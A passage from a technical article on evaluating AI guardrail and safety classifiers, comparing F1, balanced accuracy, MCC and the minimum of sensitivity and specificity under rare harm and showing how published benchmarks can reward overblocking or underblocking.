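Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes, does not solve the problem because, as Collot and colleagues point out, both scores still depend on the class ratio. In the example, macro-F1 also peaks at cut-off 2 on the original test set and at cut-off 4 on the rebalanced one. Rebalancing raises macro-F1 at cut-off 4 from 0.658 to 0.858.

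### Tuning a classifier when harm is rare

As harm becomes rarer, accuracy's exchange rate of (1−π)/π grows without limit, so fewer groups of cases are worth flagging. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, 100 of 10,000 cases are positive. A screen that catches 80 of them with 495 false alarms has an accuracy of 0.949, while flagging nothing has an accuracy of 0.990. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) warns that optimising accuracy sometimes produces classifiers that never predict the rare class.

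F1 has a milder version of the same problem. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, study it using the slope of the ROC curve at the metric's best cut-off, which stays comparable when prevalence changes. They show that for F1 this slope tends to infinity as prevalence approaches zero, even in the simplest model, where the two classes' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

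Each entry in the next table is the sensitivity of the classifier that maximises the metric. The table uses bell curves two standard deviations apart, as in Di Martino and colleagues' second example. The F1 column follows from the cut-offs that Holzmann and Klar calculate.

| Prevalence | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
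| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.13 | 0.84 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

A builder who watches only the probability cut-off may not notice that sensitivity has fallen. In one of Holzmann and Klar's simulations with 100,000 cases, lowering prevalence from 0.3 to 0.01 reduced the best probability cut-off for F1.5, a version of F1 that favours sensitivity, from 0.25 to 0.10. A lower cut-off flags more cases if their probabilities stay the same, but lower prevalence reduces every case's probability of being positive. Here the probabilities fell faster than the cut-off, so sensitivity halved, from 0.87 to 0.43.

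Holzmann and Klar found the same pattern in credit records of 150,000 people, 6.7% of whom had fallen at least 90 days behind on a payment. They lowered this prevalence to 1.4% by keeping everyone who had not defaulted and a random fifth of those who had. They then chose the cut-offs that maximised F1 on the test data. Sensitivity fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for logistic regression, from 0.50 to 0.21 for random forests, and from 0.49 to 0.19 for gradient boosting. The ROC curves for gradient boosting were much the same on both versions of the test data, so its drop in sensitivity came mainly from the change in cut-off.

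### Is the loss of sensitivity a mistake?

That depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is always as bad as *k* false alarms, the cut-off with the lowest total loss is where the ROC slope equals (1−π)/(πk), which also rises as π, the share of harmful cases, falls. With *k* fixed, a builder *should* accept lower sensitivity when almost every extra flag falls on a benign case.

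Balanced accuracy keeps the slope at 1, which is right only if *k* equals (1−π)/π. It therefore treats a miss as 9 times as bad as a false alarm at a prevalence of 10%, 99 times at 1% and 999 times at 0.1%. In the bell-curve example, maximising F1 treats a miss as about 2, 5 and 15 times as bad at the same prevalences. Accuracy always treats the two errors as equally bad. Holzmann and Klar want metrics that protect sensitivity, but they also say that balanced accuracy's complete indifference to prevalence may be undesirable.

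*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) acknowledges the fixed-cost argument but replies that in fields such as financial supervision, the cost of a miss rises as events become rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/π. This seems doubtful for most safety classifiers. A response that helps someone make a weapon does the same damage whether such requests make up one prompt in ten or one in a thousand. Rare *kinds* of harm may well be worse than common ones, but a builder can directly assign a higher cost to missing them.

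F1 can also be wrong in the other direction. Baygin and colleagues simulated a prevalence of 10%, with a miss counting 20 times as much as a false alarm. The cut-off tuned for F1 had a weighted loss of 474 per 1,000 cases, compared with 308 for the one tuned for balanced accuracy and 280 for the one tuned to minimise the loss itself. Balanced accuracy implicitly counted a miss 9 times as much as a false alarm, which was much closer to the true ratio of 20 than F1's implied ratio of less than 2.

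### Metrics with a limit on the exchange rate

Holzmann and Klar propose a compromise: let the exchange rate rise as harm becomes rarer, but only up to a limit. Their simplest modified F1 adds a constant *d* to the denominator and rescales the result so that a perfect classifier still scores 1:

Modified F1 = (2π + d)·TPR / (d + π(1+TPR) + (1−π)(1−TNR))

The modified F1 equals ordinary F1 when *d* = 0. For any larger *d*, the exchange rate never exceeds 1/*d*. If *d* is 0.1, the best classifier flags every case whose score is more than ten times as common among harmful cases as among benign ones, no matter how rare harm is. On the four example cut-offs, ordinary F1 peaks at cut-off 1 once prevalence falls below 8%, while the modified version with *d* = 0.1 still peaks at cut-off 2.

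They modify the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between a classifier's flags and the true labels, in a similar way. As its constant grows, the modified version approaches Youden's J and so selects the same classifier as balanced accuracy. These are the results for random forests on the credit data:

| Metric maximised | Sensitivity at 6.7% | Specificity at 6.7% | Sensitivity at 1.4% | Specificity at 1.4% |
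|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| MCC | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Modified F1, *d* = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Modified F1, *d* = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Modified MCC, *d* = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

The extra sensitivity comes with more false alarms. At a prevalence of 1.4%, replacing F1 with the modified F1 (*d* = 0.1) raises sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowers precision from about 0.16 to 0.10. With *d* = 0.5, precision is about 0.05. The theory does not determine which *d* to use. Holzmann and Klar suggest trying several values and comparing the resulting points on the ROC curve. The builder still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each case caught.

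Nikolopoulos proposes a metric without a prevalence term, TPR / (α·FPR + 1 − α), in which a larger α penalises false alarms more. On the example cut-offs, it peaks at cut-off 4 with α = 0.5 and at cut-off 2 with α = 0.9, whatever the prevalence. Balanced accuracy passes the paper's own test for stability because its trade-off between TPR and FPR does not change with prevalence, although Nikolopoulos lists it among the metrics that become unstable when events are rare.

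### Should a score depend on prevalence?

Collot and colleagues think a metric's verdict should not depend on the share of positive cases, because they want to use labelled sets with different class ratios to choose between judges. Guesné and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example from chemistry. A model predicts a property of 2,000 compounds, 60% of them positive, with a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.85. The modellers then drop 1,000 compounds that are too unlike its training data. Sensitivity rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89, but 90% of the remaining compounds are positive. The Matthews correlation therefore falls from 0.520 to 0.377 and accuracy from 0.748 to 0.728, so anyone who looked only at those two scores would conclude that the model had become worse.

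Other researchers object that a metric based only on sensitivity and specificity does not measure precision. Chicco and colleagues give the example of a test with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.95, used on 100,001 people of whom 101 are ill. It finds 100 of them and raises 5,000 false alarms. Balanced accuracy is 0.97 and the minimum is 0.95, but only 2% of the alarms are correct and the Matthews correlation is 0.136. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) write that false alarms in settings such as hospitals waste staff time, and that people who see too many may start to ignore real alarms. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) likewise calls rates that do not vary with prevalence a partial perspective.

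The case for the Matthews correlation as the remedy comes mainly from one group. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argued that accuracy and F1 can look far too good on imbalanced data. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, extended the argument to the area under the ROC curve. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and with *q* as the share of cases flagged it can be written as

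MCC = (TPR + TNR − 1) · √(π(1−π) / (q(1−q)))

According to Chicco and colleagues, the Matthews correlation coefficient is high only if sensitivity, specificity, precision, and the share of passed cases that are benign are all high. High balanced accuracy guarantees only three of these four rates, and when harm is rare, precision is the one that can be low.

Chicco and colleagues accept that F1 can be the better choice when the positive class matters more than the negative one. F1 ignores true negatives, so padding a test set with easy benign cases cannot raise it, but can raise the Matthews correlation. Baygin and colleagues take a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and increase the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. The correlation rises from −0.100 to 0.899. Balanced accuracy would also rise, from 0.45 to 0.95.

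But the Matthews correlation also depends on prevalence. At the fixed rates in the first table of this section, it falls from 0.704 to 0.074 as prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.001. On the example cut-offs, it peaks at cut-off 1 when 10% of prompts are harmful and at cut-off 4 when half are, a larger shift than F1's. Chicco and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and give an example. One published classifier has sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 on a balanced dataset, and another has 0.8 for both on a dataset with 5% positives. The Matthews correlation is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, although the second is better on both rates. For comparisons across datasets, they recommend Youden's J, which ranks classifiers exactly as balanced accuracy does.

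*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises a different objection, that the Matthews correlation favours classifiers whose decisions are split more unevenly between the two classes. Suppose 10% of cases are harmful, one classifier has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.98, and another has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.72. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 for both, but the Matthews correlation is 0.73 for the classifier that misses more harmful cases and 0.44 for the one that raises more false alarms. That ranking may suit some uses, but it isn't based on the costs of the errors. The paper recommends calculating expected cost directly.

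The objection about useless alarms also depends on the test set having the same prevalence as the setting where the classifier will run. On a test set that is half positive, the medical test with 5,000 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.97 and a Matthews correlation of 0.94, even though 98% of its alarms will be wrong in use. Chicco and colleagues themselves say that when a test set's prevalence is arbitrary, it may be best to ignore the metrics that depend on it.

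A better approach is to measure sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (TNR), then calculate precision or F1 at the prevalence expected in use. Guesné and colleagues give formulas for recalculating metrics at a different prevalence and suggest 50% as a common reference for comparing models. At that prevalence, the Matthews correlation becomes (TPR + TNR − 1) / √(1 − (TPR − TNR)²). In their chemistry example, this balanced version rises from 0.538 to 0.610, in line with both rates. Holzmann and Klar recommend plotting sensitivity against 1 minus precision for several possible prevalences, alongside the ROC curve. These methods make the assumed prevalence explicit, which matters a great deal when a classifier will screen live traffic that contains very little harm.

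### When the two rates themselves shift

Balanced accuracy and the minimum don't depend on prevalence only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Baygin and colleagues state this condition, and Holzmann and Klar's lower bound on sensitivity also requires the cases within each class to keep the same distribution. Holzmann and Klar met that requirement in their credit experiment by removing defaulters at random. People who build safety test sets often change the mix within a class as well as the prevalence, for example by adding benign prompts that look harmful.

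Specificity averages over kinds of benign prompt, weighted by how common each kind is, just as accuracy averages over the two classes. Suppose the 900 benign prompts in the running example include 700 ordinary prompts and 200 borderline ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A second test set has the same 100 harmful prompts, but 300 ordinary and 600 borderline benign ones. Prevalence is 10% in both sets, and the classifier's flag rate for each kind of prompt is the same in both.

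| Cut-off | Ordinary prompts flagged | Borderline prompts flagged | Specificity, first set | Specificity, second set | Balanced accuracy, second set | Minimum, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 0.967 | 0.900 | **0.800** | **0.70** |
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.750 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 10% | 77.5% | 0.750 | 0.450 | 0.710 | 0.45 |

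On the first set, balanced accuracy peaks at cut-off 4 and the minimum of sensitivity and specificity peaks at cut-off 3, but on the second set both peak at cut-off 2. Sensitivity can also change between test sets if one has mostly blatant requests for harmful help and the other has mostly disguised ones.

A builder can correct for a different mix of prompts in the same way as for a different prevalence, by measuring the rate for each kind of prompt separately and weighting it by that kind's share of live traffic. This requires labelling prompts by kind and estimating how common each kind is. This method cannot correct for kinds of prompt missing from the test set.

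## Which metrics can be raised by flagging too much or too little?

A classifier that flags every case, or none, gives no information about which cases are harmful. Some metrics still give it a fairly high score, and a builder can raise a real classifier's score on those metrics by moving it towards flagging everything or nothing.

### Classifiers that ignore the content

Flagging everything gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and flagging nothing reverses these values. A third useless classifier flips a fair coin for each case, so its sensitivity and specificity both average 0.5. The table gives all three classifiers' scores at prevalence π.

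| Classifier | Accuracy | F1, harmful class positive | F1, benign class positive | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | π | 2π/(1+π) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flag nothing | 1−π | 0 | 2(1−π)/(2−π) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 2π/(1+2π) | 2(1−π)/(3−2π) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Giving every prompt the label of the larger class can raise accuracy. In the running test set, 100 of the 1,000 prompts are harmful, so flagging nothing scores 0.90. Cut-offs 3 and 4 score lower (0.850 and 0.772), even though they catch 85 and 97 of the harmful prompts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) calls accuracy insufficient on its own for this reason.

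Among classifiers that ignore the content, the one that flags everything gets the highest F1, which is 0.667 on a balanced test set, 0.182 when 10% of cases are harmful and 0.020 when 1% are. To maximise F1, a classifier should flag every case whose probability of harm is above half the best achievable F1. A classifier that ignores the content gives every case the same probability, π, the share of cases that are harmful. Its cut-off is π/(1+π), which is below π, so it flags everything. An F1 of 0.60 is therefore worse than flagging everything on a balanced set, but may be good on a set where 7% of prompts are harmful.

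Treating the benign class as positive reverses this. Flagging nothing then gives an F1 of 0.947 on the running test set, higher than cut-off 3 (0.911) or cut-off 4 (0.856). *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) uses a *weighted* F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores in proportion to their sizes. Weighted F1 also favours flagging little when most prompts are benign. On the same test set, flagging nothing gives a weighted F1 of 0.853, compared with 0.816 for cut-off 4.

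Balanced accuracy is 0.5 at any prevalence for a classifier that flags everything, one that flags nothing, and one that flags by a fair coin toss, so a higher score requires some ability to tell the classes apart. The minimum of sensitivity and specificity is 0 for the first two and 0.5 for the coin toss, although the coin toss is no more informative.

### Two filters that are almost constant

*AgentTrust* (2026) describes a tool that checks an AI agent's commands before they run, and compares it with simpler filters. One filter, a list of 50 text patterns for well-known dangerous commands, never blocks a safe command but misses most dangerous ones. Another is NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's framework for moderating chatbots, which the developers adapted to judge commands. It catches every dangerous command but also blocks nearly all safe ones, including routine ones such as `git status`.

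The developers ran both filters on their own 300 scenarios and on a separate set of 630. The last three columns are calculated from the reported error rates.

| Test set | Filter | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios | Pattern list | 0.116 | 1.000 | 0.493 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 300 scenarios | NeMo Guardrails | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.447 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
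| 630 scenarios | Pattern list | 0.148 | 1.000 | 0.379 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 630 scenarios | NeMo Guardrails | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.551 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

(Some scenarios carry a third label, "warn". Accuracy includes them, and both filters get them all wrong. The other columns leave them out.)

The pattern list has the higher accuracy on the first set and NeMo Guardrails on the second, mainly because 43% of the commands in the first set should be blocked, compared with 55% in the second. F1 reaches 0.79 for a filter that blocks 98% of safe commands. Balanced accuracy stays close to 0.5 and the minimum of sensitivity and specificity close to 0 in all four rows, which describes both filters fairly.

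### Average F1 in a published comparison

In June 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in partnership with NVIDIA, published a comparison of guardrail models. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks them by F1 averaged over three test sets:

- WildGuardTest comes from Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*. It mixes plain requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and includes benign prompts of both kinds.
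- ToxicChat comes from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, who collected real prompts from the public demo of a chatbot called Vicuna. About 7% are toxic.
- XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that contain alarming words. Its purpose is to reveal classifiers that block too much.

WildGuardTest has 1,725 items, but Artificial Analysis dropped those without usable labels, leaving 1,699. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) counts 754 harmful prompts in a version of the same size. From these two numbers, we can calculate what a guardrail would score if it flagged every prompt.

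| Test set | Prompts | Harmful | Share harmful | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 754 | 44% | 0.615 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 362 | 7% | 0.133 |
| XSTest | 450 | 200 | 44% | 0.615 |
| Average | | | | 0.454 |

A guardrail that caught 29% of the harmful prompts in each set and never raised a false alarm would also average 0.454. The two guardrails would be useless, or nearly useless, in opposite ways, and a reader could not tell them apart from the headline score.

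Flagging everything gets an F1 of 0.615 on XSTest, even though the set was designed to catch overblocking. Because XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, a point of specificity adds less to F1 than a point of sensitivity until F1 reaches about 0.89. Suppose guardrail A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.84 on XSTest, and guardrail B has 1.00 and 0.60. B catches 40 more unsafe prompts and blocks 60 more safe ones, and both have an F1 of 0.80. The minimum of sensitivity and specificity is 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B.

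If the two guardrails had the same rates on the other sets, they would also tie on WildGuardTest, where the class ratio is almost the same. Only ToxicChat would separate them, with an F1 of 0.41 for A and 0.28 for B. Nearly all of the penalty for B's overblocking therefore comes from ToxicChat, which makes up one third of the average. Artificial Analysis weights the sets equally so that ToxicChat, by far the largest, does not dominate. This is reasonable, but it gives two thirds of the score to sets on which overblocking lowers F1 only slightly.

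Artificial Analysis uses F1 but also plots sensitivity against specificity for each model, because F1 "does not show where the errors come from" and the right balance depends on the product. It suggests favouring specificity for consumer chat and creative tools, and sensitivity for clinical tools and child safety, where a single miss can be unacceptable. A buyer with either kind of product would learn more from that plot than from the F1 ranking.

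*TRACE* puts more trust in F1, describing a high score as a sign that a guardrail blocks unsafe content while letting safe content pass. How true this is depends on the proportion of unsafe prompts in the test set. On a balanced set, a guardrail can reach an F1 of 0.80 while blocking half of benign prompts, and 0.90 while blocking 22% of them. On ToxicChat, a guardrail with a false-positive rate above 4% cannot reach an F1 of 0.80.

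### Benchmarks that reward sensitivity alone

Some test sets contain no benign cases, so overblocking cannot lower a classifier's score on them under any metric. Red Hat's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) gives the example of a two-line program that answers "BLOCK" to every prompt and so has perfect accuracy on any test set made up only of risky prompts. The article recommends mixing in prompts that a guardrail should allow.

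The article's own results show that even when a benchmark mixes harmful and benign prompts, accuracy and F1 can favour a classifier that flags everything. The reported rates imply that about 57% of the prompts in its benchmark for prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions) are harmful. A guardrail based on text patterns had a sensitivity of 0.165 and a specificity of 0.967. Always answering "BLOCK" would score higher than this guardrail on accuracy (0.57 to 0.51) and F1 (0.73 to 0.28), but lower on balanced accuracy (0.50 to 0.57) and the minimum of sensitivity and specificity (0 to 0.17). With the benign class as positive, the guardrail's F1 is 0.63, barely above the 0.60 for allowing everything.

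All-harmful sets are common in guardrail evaluations. *Granite Guardian* (2024) tests IBM's family of guard models on several datasets, including the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests and 239 from HarmBench, all harmful. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) ranks 35 guard models on 19 groups of datasets, seven of which have no benign class and so measure only sensitivity. The paper states that those seven scores do not measure overblocking, but it still includes them in the ranking, which uses the geometric mean of all 19. Suppose a guard scores 0.80 on every group. If it flags more and rises to 0.95 on the seven all-harmful groups, its scores on the other 12 could all fall to 0.73 and its geometric mean would still be higher than before.

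A benchmark can also include benign cases but ignore them when ranking models. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) test 14 guards on 79,331 samples, of which 35,938 are safe. They rank the guards by recall (sensitivity), so a guard that flagged every sample would come first. They call recall the critical metric because they consider a miss riskier than a false alarm.

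They also report accuracy and F1, and readers can calculate specificity from accuracy and sensitivity. The table compares four of the guards with one that flags everything.

| Guard | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard (Alibaba) | 0.840 | 0.539 | 0.756 | 0.690 | 0.539 |
| Nemotron Safety (NVIDIA) | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.761 | 0.730 | 0.688 |
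| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 0.688 | 0.749 | 0.726 | 0.718 | 0.688 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard (OpenAI) | 0.249 | 0.928 | 0.380 | 0.588 | 0.249 |
| Flag everything | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

Qwen Guard, the paper's winner, blocks 46% of the safe samples. Among the 14 guards, it ranks first by sensitivity, second by F1, fifth by accuracy, seventh by balanced accuracy and eighth by the minimum of sensitivity and specificity. Eight of the 14 have a lower F1 than a classifier that flags everything. Harsh and colleagues are right that a sensitivity of 0.25 is too low for most purposes, whatever the specificity, but sensitivity doesn't measure how many safe samples a guard blocks.

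Qwen Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and its first place also depends on the researchers' decision to count "controversial" as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard's sensitivity would have been 0.468 and it would have ranked tenth. The precision they report for that scoring implies a specificity of 0.931.

| "Controversial" counts as | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Minimum |
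|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.468 | 0.931 | 0.613 | 0.699 | 0.468 |
| Unsafe | 0.840 | 0.539 | 0.756 | 0.690 | 0.539 |

This is *one-sided tuning*, raising a score by improving one rate at the expense of the other. Both rows use the same model. Sensitivity rises by 37 points and specificity falls by 39, so balanced accuracy drops slightly, while F1 rises by 14 points. The minimum also rises, because sensitivity was by far the lower rate, but it would start to fall if specificity fell any further.

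### From the plain average to the minimum

A classifier that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, no better than random guessing, but flagging too much or too little can still raise the score. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.45 has a balanced accuracy of 0.725, while one with 0.70 for both has 0.70. The first scores higher despite wrongly flagging 55% of benign cases, because its sensitivity is 30 points higher and its specificity is only 25 points lower. If the metric is the minimum of sensitivity and specificity, the first scores 0.45 and the second 0.70.

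There are intermediate options. The plain (arithmetic) average and the minimum belong to one family of averages:

M = ((TPRᵖ + TNRᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the arithmetic mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean, the square root of TPR × TNR, as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches −∞. The exchange rate, the sensitivity needed to make up for each point of specificity lost, is (TPR/TNR)^(1−p). For every p below 1, this rate rises as specificity falls further behind sensitivity.

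The table gives scores for five operating points, each written as sensitivity / specificity. Scores above 0.70 are in bold and show where a classifier with unequal sensitivity and specificity beats the one with equal values.

| Average | Exchange rate | 0.70 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.45 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (balanced accuracy) | 1 | 0.700 | **0.725** | **0.750** | **0.775** | 0.500 |
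| Geometric | TPR/TNR | 0.700 | 0.671 | **0.707** | **0.742** | 0 |
| Harmonic | (TPR/TNR)² | 0.700 | 0.621 | 0.667 | **0.710** | 0 |
| Minimum | 0, then infinite | 0.700 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0 |

Compare a classifier whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.70 with one that has perfect sensitivity. The second scores higher on the arithmetic mean if its specificity is above 0.40, on the geometric mean above 0.49, on the harmonic mean above 0.54 and on the minimum above 0.70. The harmonic mean's threshold is much closer to the geometric mean's than to the minimum's, so it penalises imbalance less here than its reputation suggests. Of the running example's four cut-offs, cut-off 4 gives the highest geometric mean (0.853) and balanced accuracy, while cut-off 3 gives the highest harmonic mean (0.850) and minimum.

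All of these averages are in use for guardrails or related classifiers. GuardArena, a small leaderboard for English and Turkish, sorts guards by the plain mean of their miss rate and false-alarm rate, which equals 1 minus balanced accuracy. The site calls this a convenience rather than a verdict. OpenAI has used the product of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks classifiers as their geometric mean does, and at least one tool for tuning guardrails maximises the minimum of the two.

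A leaderboard from HiveTrace, whose researchers also wrote the 35-guard comparison, scores each dataset by the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, so that "the weaker side pulls the score down". F1 is also a harmonic mean, but of *precision* and sensitivity, and a classifier that flags everything still has a precision of π. Flagging everything on a balanced dataset therefore scores 0.667 on F1 and 0 on HiveTrace's measure. Plain F1 is still the more familiar metric, and the GuardBench leaderboard reports it.

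### What the minimum does not prevent

A builder can't raise the minimum of sensitivity and specificity by sacrificing the weaker rate to improve the other, but can still raise both rates by choosing easier cases.

Easy benign examples raise specificity, and ToxicChat has many. To save work, Lin and colleagues ran an automated toxicity scorer on the prompts and accepted the lowest-scoring ones as non-toxic without reading them. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) uses a smaller version of the test set, with the same 362 toxic prompts but 2,491 benign ones instead of 4,721. This version is probably the portion that people labelled. A guard that flags 20% of the 2,491 benign prompts has a specificity of 0.80. If it passes all the other 2,230, its specificity on the full set is 0.89. When specificity is lower than sensitivity, the minimum of the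 two also rises, but F1 stays the same because it is calculated without true negatives.

The difficulty of the benign prompts can even decide which guard scores higher. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues released with their test set. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. For each guard, the paper gives the block rate on harmful prompts minus the block rate on benign ones, from which specificity can be calculated.

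| Guard | Sensitivity | Specificity, ordinary benign prompts | Specificity, hard benign prompts | Minimum, ordinary | Minimum, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.22 | **0.87** | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.81 | **0.81** |

On ordinary prompts, WildGuard has a higher minimum of sensitivity and specificity than Llama Guard 3, and a higher balanced accuracy (0.935 against 0.90). On prompts selected for looking harmful, Llama Guard 3 has a much higher minimum, and its balanced accuracy is 0.855 against WildGuard's 0.61.

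The choice of harmful cases matters just as much. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of violations and on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against AI agents. It flagged 85% of the harmful cases in the first and 54% in the second, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 10%, so the minimum of sensitivity and specificity was 0.85 on one test and 0.54 on the other. The paper attributes this to categories of harmful content carrying over only partly to violations of an agent's rules.

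Developers who assemble their own test sets can influence their classifier's ranking, even when they act in good faith. Oblakov and colleagues' guard ranks third of 35 on all 19 test groups but fifth on the 16 public ones. They built the other three and used them during development. They report both ranks and disclose that at least 27% of their Russian prompt-injection set overlaps with the guard's training data. The guard's sensitivity on that set is 0.999.

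Averaging over datasets can also hide the imbalance that the minimum is supposed to expose. Suppose a guard has a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0.40 on one test set, and 0.40 and 1.00 on another. Averaging each rate across the sets and then taking the lower average gives 0.70, while taking the minimum on each set first gives 0.40 both times. Averaging first rewards a guard that overblocks one kind of traffic and underblocks another, so the minimum should come before any averaging. HiveTrace's leaderboard also combines the two rates within each dataset first, but uses their harmonic mean, which would give this guard 0.57 on each set. It then combines related datasets with another harmonic mean, so that easy datasets can't hide a poor result on a similar one.

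Pooling all the cases into one large set has a similar effect, because small datasets barely change the overall score. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, Qwen Guard catches 84% of unsafe samples overall but only 55% of those from StrongREJECT, a collection of forbidden requests. The next four guards in the ranking catch all of the StrongREJECT samples. StrongREJECT contributes only 154 of the 43,393 unsafe samples, so catching all of them would have raised Qwen Guard's overall sensitivity by less than 0.2 percentage points.

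## What does the minimum guarantee, and what does it cost?

Maximising the lower of sensitivity and specificity gives a builder a guaranteed lower limit on accuracy. Even if the share of harmful cases changes after testing, accuracy cannot fall below the lower of the two rates, as long as both rates stay the same.

### A floor under accuracy

For a fixed cut-off, accuracy at prevalence p is p·TPR + (1−p)·TNR, a straight line that runs from TNR, when no case is harmful, to TPR, when every case is. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so the lowest accuracy over all prevalences is min(TPR, TNR). The cut-off with the highest minimum is therefore also the one with the highest worst-case accuracy. The argument applies equally to a choice between finished classifiers. These are the lines for the four example cut-offs:

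| Cut-off | Accuracy, none harmful | 10% harmful | 50% harmful | All harmful | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.967 | 0.940 | 0.833 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.85** |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.772 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.75 |

The minimum of sensitivity and specificity sets a floor on accuracy but not on precision. At a prevalence of 0.1%, cut-off 3 still classifies 85% of cases correctly, but fewer than 1% of the cases it flags are true positives.

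### The game against nature

In the 2016 first version of *Optimal threshold estimation for binary classifiers using game theory*, Sanchez reaches the same cut-off by treating classification as a game between the classifier, which chooses a cut-off, and nature, which chooses the probability that a case is positive. The classifier's payoff is 1 for a correct label and 0 for an error, so its average payoff is its accuracy, and nature gains whatever the classifier loses. Under the minimax principle, the classifier chooses the cut-off with the highest worst-case average payoff. On a continuous ROC curve, this is where sensitivity equals specificity.

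Sanchez's derivation has a small gap. It treats the points where the derivative of accuracy with respect to prevalence is zero (TPR = TNR) as minima, but accuracy is constant in prevalence there. The conclusion still holds because the straight-line argument gives the same answer.

The treatment of unequal costs is less secure. The paper states that the analysis also holds when the two errors have different costs, but doesn't derive this. Suppose a miss costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f. The expected loss per case is

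p·C_m·(1−TPR) + (1−p)·C_f·(1−TNR)

This is also a straight line in p, so its highest value is the larger of C_m·(1−TPR) and C_f·(1−TNR). To minimise that value, a builder has to make these two products equal, which means equal error rates only if C_m = C_f. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier*, call the result the "equal risk" and note that any point on the ROC curve can be the worst case for some ratio of C_m to C_f. In the running example, cut-off 3 has the lowest worst-case loss only if a miss is between 0.5 and 1.67 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 1.67, cut-off 4 is better.

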